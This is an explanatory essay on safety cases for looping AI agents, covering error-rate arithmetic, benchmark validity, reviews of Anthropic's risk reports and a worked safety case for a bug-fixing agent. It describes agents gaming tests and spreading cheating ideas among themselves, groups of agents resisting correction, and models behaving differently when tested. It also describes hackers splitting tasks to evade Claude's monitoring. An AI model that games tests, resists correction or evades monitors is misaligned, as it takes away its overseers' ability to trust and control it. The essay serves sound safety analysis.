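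A loop makes each argument harder to support. Testers have to measure what a model can do with the agent's tools, because tools add to its abilities. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a study in which a model with tools answered 27.3% of a set of questions about time correctly, while a similar model without tools answered 3.9% correctly.

An argument from containment needs evidence both that the safeguards work and that they are running. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), they were off in one group of conversations for eleven months. Good test results for the filters would not have been evidence that those conversations were protected.

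We can trust a model only if it behaves in use as it did in tests, which is doubtful if it can tell when it is being tested. This was METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but a developer can't have it before releasing a model.

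Developers usually combine the arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, considers misalignment, in which a model acts on aims that its developers didn't intend. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that appears only in some contexts. It considers safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that appears in all contexts. Its safety case for that kind therefore relies mostly on the models not being misaligned in this way or being too weak to act on it.

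### One bad answer in 10,000

A much simpler case might say: "The model misbehaves on 1 prompt in 10,000, so the agent is safe." This is an argument from trust with a single number as its evidence. If an agent calls the model 500 times in a run, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one bad output in the run is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

A company with 10,000 runs a day would have about 500 bad outputs a day, spread across about 490 runs.

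That doesn't show that the agent is dangerous either, because a bad output might be a rude sentence in a log file or a command that deletes a folder. Whether it does harm depends on what the scaffold does with the output and whether anything repairs the damage. In the following table, the assumptions after the first row are invented.

| Stage | Assumption | Number per day |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 1 in 10,000 of 5 million calls | 500 |
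| Harmful actions | 1 bad output in 50 leads to a harmful action | 10 |
| Harm that remains | Tests and backups repair 9 in 10 | 1 |

The last row also assumes that someone stops the loop before the agent repeats the remaining harmful action. If the agent repeats it every five seconds and stopping the loop takes ten minutes, the agent could repeat it 120 times. Under different assumptions, the one harmful action a day could become a hundred a day or one a year. The company has to check each assumption by taking measurements in its own loop.

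The safety case also has to show whether errors cluster. An average of 500 bad outputs a day could mean 500 every day, or none for 99 days and 50,000 on the hundredth, perhaps because every copy of the agent reads the same misleading web page. On the assumptions in the table, staff would face 1,000 harmful actions that day instead of ten. If such days occur at random, a month of testing has a 74% chance of missing them.

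To be 95% confident that the rate of bad answers is below the original figure of 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 independent prompts without a bad answer. To get the share of runs with a bad output below 1%, the rate must be below about 1 in 50,000, which takes 150,000 clean answers to show. A set of 300 complete runs without a bad output supports the same conclusion and also takes 150,000 calls. Testing whole runs is better because errors within a run don't have to be independent and the prompts come from a working loop.

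### Why a good questionnaire score may not carry over

Many safety scores come from questionnaires in which a model reads about a situation and states what it would do. In one item from the TrustLLM benchmark, the model plays a babysitter and chooses between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe. Almost any model can choose correctly, but the choice may be weak evidence of what an agent would do.

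Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young compare such tests with personality questionnaires. A test of extraversion is useful only if people who score high on it behave like extraverts, a property psychologists call construct validity. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young doubt that questionnaires have construct validity for agents, because an agent differs from a model answering a question in its inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing.

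Inputs matter because a model's answers often change when only the wording of the prompt changes. If two descriptions of what a model would do in the same situation conflict, at least one must be wrong.

The babysitter question allows only two outputs, both written by its author, but an agent may have a harmful option that no test author thought of.

An agent also interacts with its surroundings over time. Some jailbreaks (inputs designed to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse) escalate gradually over a conversation, so a test with a single question can't detect a model's weakness to them. One such method succeeded against GPT-4 in 56% of attempts.

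The scaffold's effect on internal processing can be large. In one study, a simple scaffold raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%.

The puzzle result and the one about tools show that scaffolds change what a model can do, but not that they change how safely it behaves. Other studies test safety more directly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite work in which models usually refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out as agents, without any jailbreak. In another study, standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks. That result weakens the reply that training has made the model safe everywhere, since much of that training compares two written answers to a short prompt.

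Even so, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the question is still open. Two of Gringras's three scaffolds barely changed the models' safety scores, but those scores also came from questionnaires, so they can't show whether a questionnaire predicts actions. A developer could test this by recording a model's answers about a set of situations and then putting the agent into realistic copies of those situations. Until someone does that for a particular model and scaffold, a good questionnaire score is weak support for a safety case.

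### Misbehaviour that begins in the context

One argument for trusting current models is that they don't seem to pursue a hidden goal from one task to the next. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that a safety case based on this evidence fails, citing the Hugging Face attack. The agents in that attack needed no lasting goal. They became set on passing the test in front of them, and copies in the same position tended to go wrong in the same way.

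Anderson describes two ways this could happen to many agents at once. An idea can spread from agent to agent, as "peers doing it" did on the message board. Something in a shared environment, such as a company's code or a popular website, can also set off the same misbehaviour in every agent that reads it. A tester who examined each agent on an ordinary day would find nothing wrong, as in the example with 99 quiet days.

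Safeguards can fail in a similar way if they cover only one agent at a time. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for espionage. The hackers got past Anthropic's monitoring by having some agents split the campaign into harmless-looking tasks and others carry them out. Anderson also cites a proof of concept by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond in which agents that each accept correction can resist it as a group. A safety case for several agents therefore needs evidence about the group. Anderson recommends monitoring the agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, which is less likely to share their weakness.

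It is uncertain how easily misbehaviour spreads between agents. Anderson notes that the OpenAI agents probably found the message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to persuade. One study he cites found that, for now, it is easy to stop bad ideas from spreading between agents. He also considers these failures less dangerous than a conspiracy of agents with a shared, lasting goal.

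His objection doesn't fully refute Anthropic's August report, because Anthropic treats context-dependent misalignment as a separate risk and acknowledges that it may be harder to find than expected. Anderson calls Anthropic's view of the present risk broadly reasonable, but he thinks Anthropic underestimates the chance of many copies failing together, and he expects many of its arguments to stop working as models improve.

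### When the argument from inability runs out

METR's reviewers also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion more than with its reasons. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

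The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If they are right, much of the case rests on an argument that will eventually stop holding. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model can cause a particular disaster, and a 1% chance that safeguards and training would both fail to prevent it. If the two are independent, the risk is 0.05%. Once a new model can definitely cause the disaster, the risk is 1%, 20 times as high, even if the safeguards and training are as good as before. The real increase would probably be larger, because a more capable model is also better at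 getting past safeguards.

It is also getting harder to tell when the argument no longer holds. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model can do (METR, 2026). METR still judged, partly from other evidence, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

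In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) judged the risk from misaligned actions "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. METR (2026) found that the February version of Anthropic's separate argument about AI that automates research didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's review of the August version, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

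A developer can prepare for this by writing down which changes the case covers. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the pilot's argument also applied to future models, but only within a specified scope. A model outside the scope needs a new case. The scope has to cover the model, the number of copies and the tools, since a change in any of these can give an agent new abilities. The developer also needs evidence for containment or trust ready before the argument from inability stops holding, because gathering it can take longer than training the next model.

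### A case for an agent that fixes bugs every hour

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that checks every hour for new bug reports, which anyone can submit. The agent edits a copy of the shop's code and runs the tests, and a programmer decides whether to publish the result. The shop claims that the agent will cause no loss or leak of customers' data in a year.

Tests of the agent's behaviour can't support this claim by themselves. The agent makes 8,760 runs a year. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run a year would be harmful on average, the shop would need about 26,000 clean test runs. It therefore has to rely on containment and review as well, and needs evidence for each of these smaller claims:

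| Claim | Evidence | What would void it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't reach customers' data | A search of its files for passwords, and attempts by the most capable available model to break out | A new tool or a more capable model |
| The network block is on | A forbidden connection that the scaffold tries every hour and that has to fail | A single connection that succeeds |
| The agent rarely proposes harmful code | Complete runs on old reports, some with hidden instructions and some about bugs that can't be fixed | A new model, or new instructions in the scaffold |
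| The programmer catches harmful code | The share of planted faults that the programmer rejects | A heavier workload or longer edits |
| One bad report can't mislead every check | Tests that give the same misleading report to the agent and to any model that reviews its code | A change of either model |
| Staff can stop the agent and undo its work | Timed drills, including at night, and a practice restoration | More copies, or fewer staff on call |

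Putting numbers to the claims can show where the case is weak. If the shop tests 300 complete runs and finds no harmful code, up to 1% of runs could still produce harmful code, which would be about 88 a year. If the programmer rejects 95% of harmful changes, about four would still go live each year, and any of them might leak data. To get below one a year, the programmer would have to catch 99%, and to show that, the programmer would have to catch every fault in a test with about 300 planted faults. The shop might do better to publish each change first on a copy of the site without real customers, or to keep the agent away from the code that handles customer data.

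If the shop later lets the agent publish its own fixes, the same 300 test runs would be compatible with 88 harmful changes a year on the live site. The shop would then need a new safety case, even though the model is the same.
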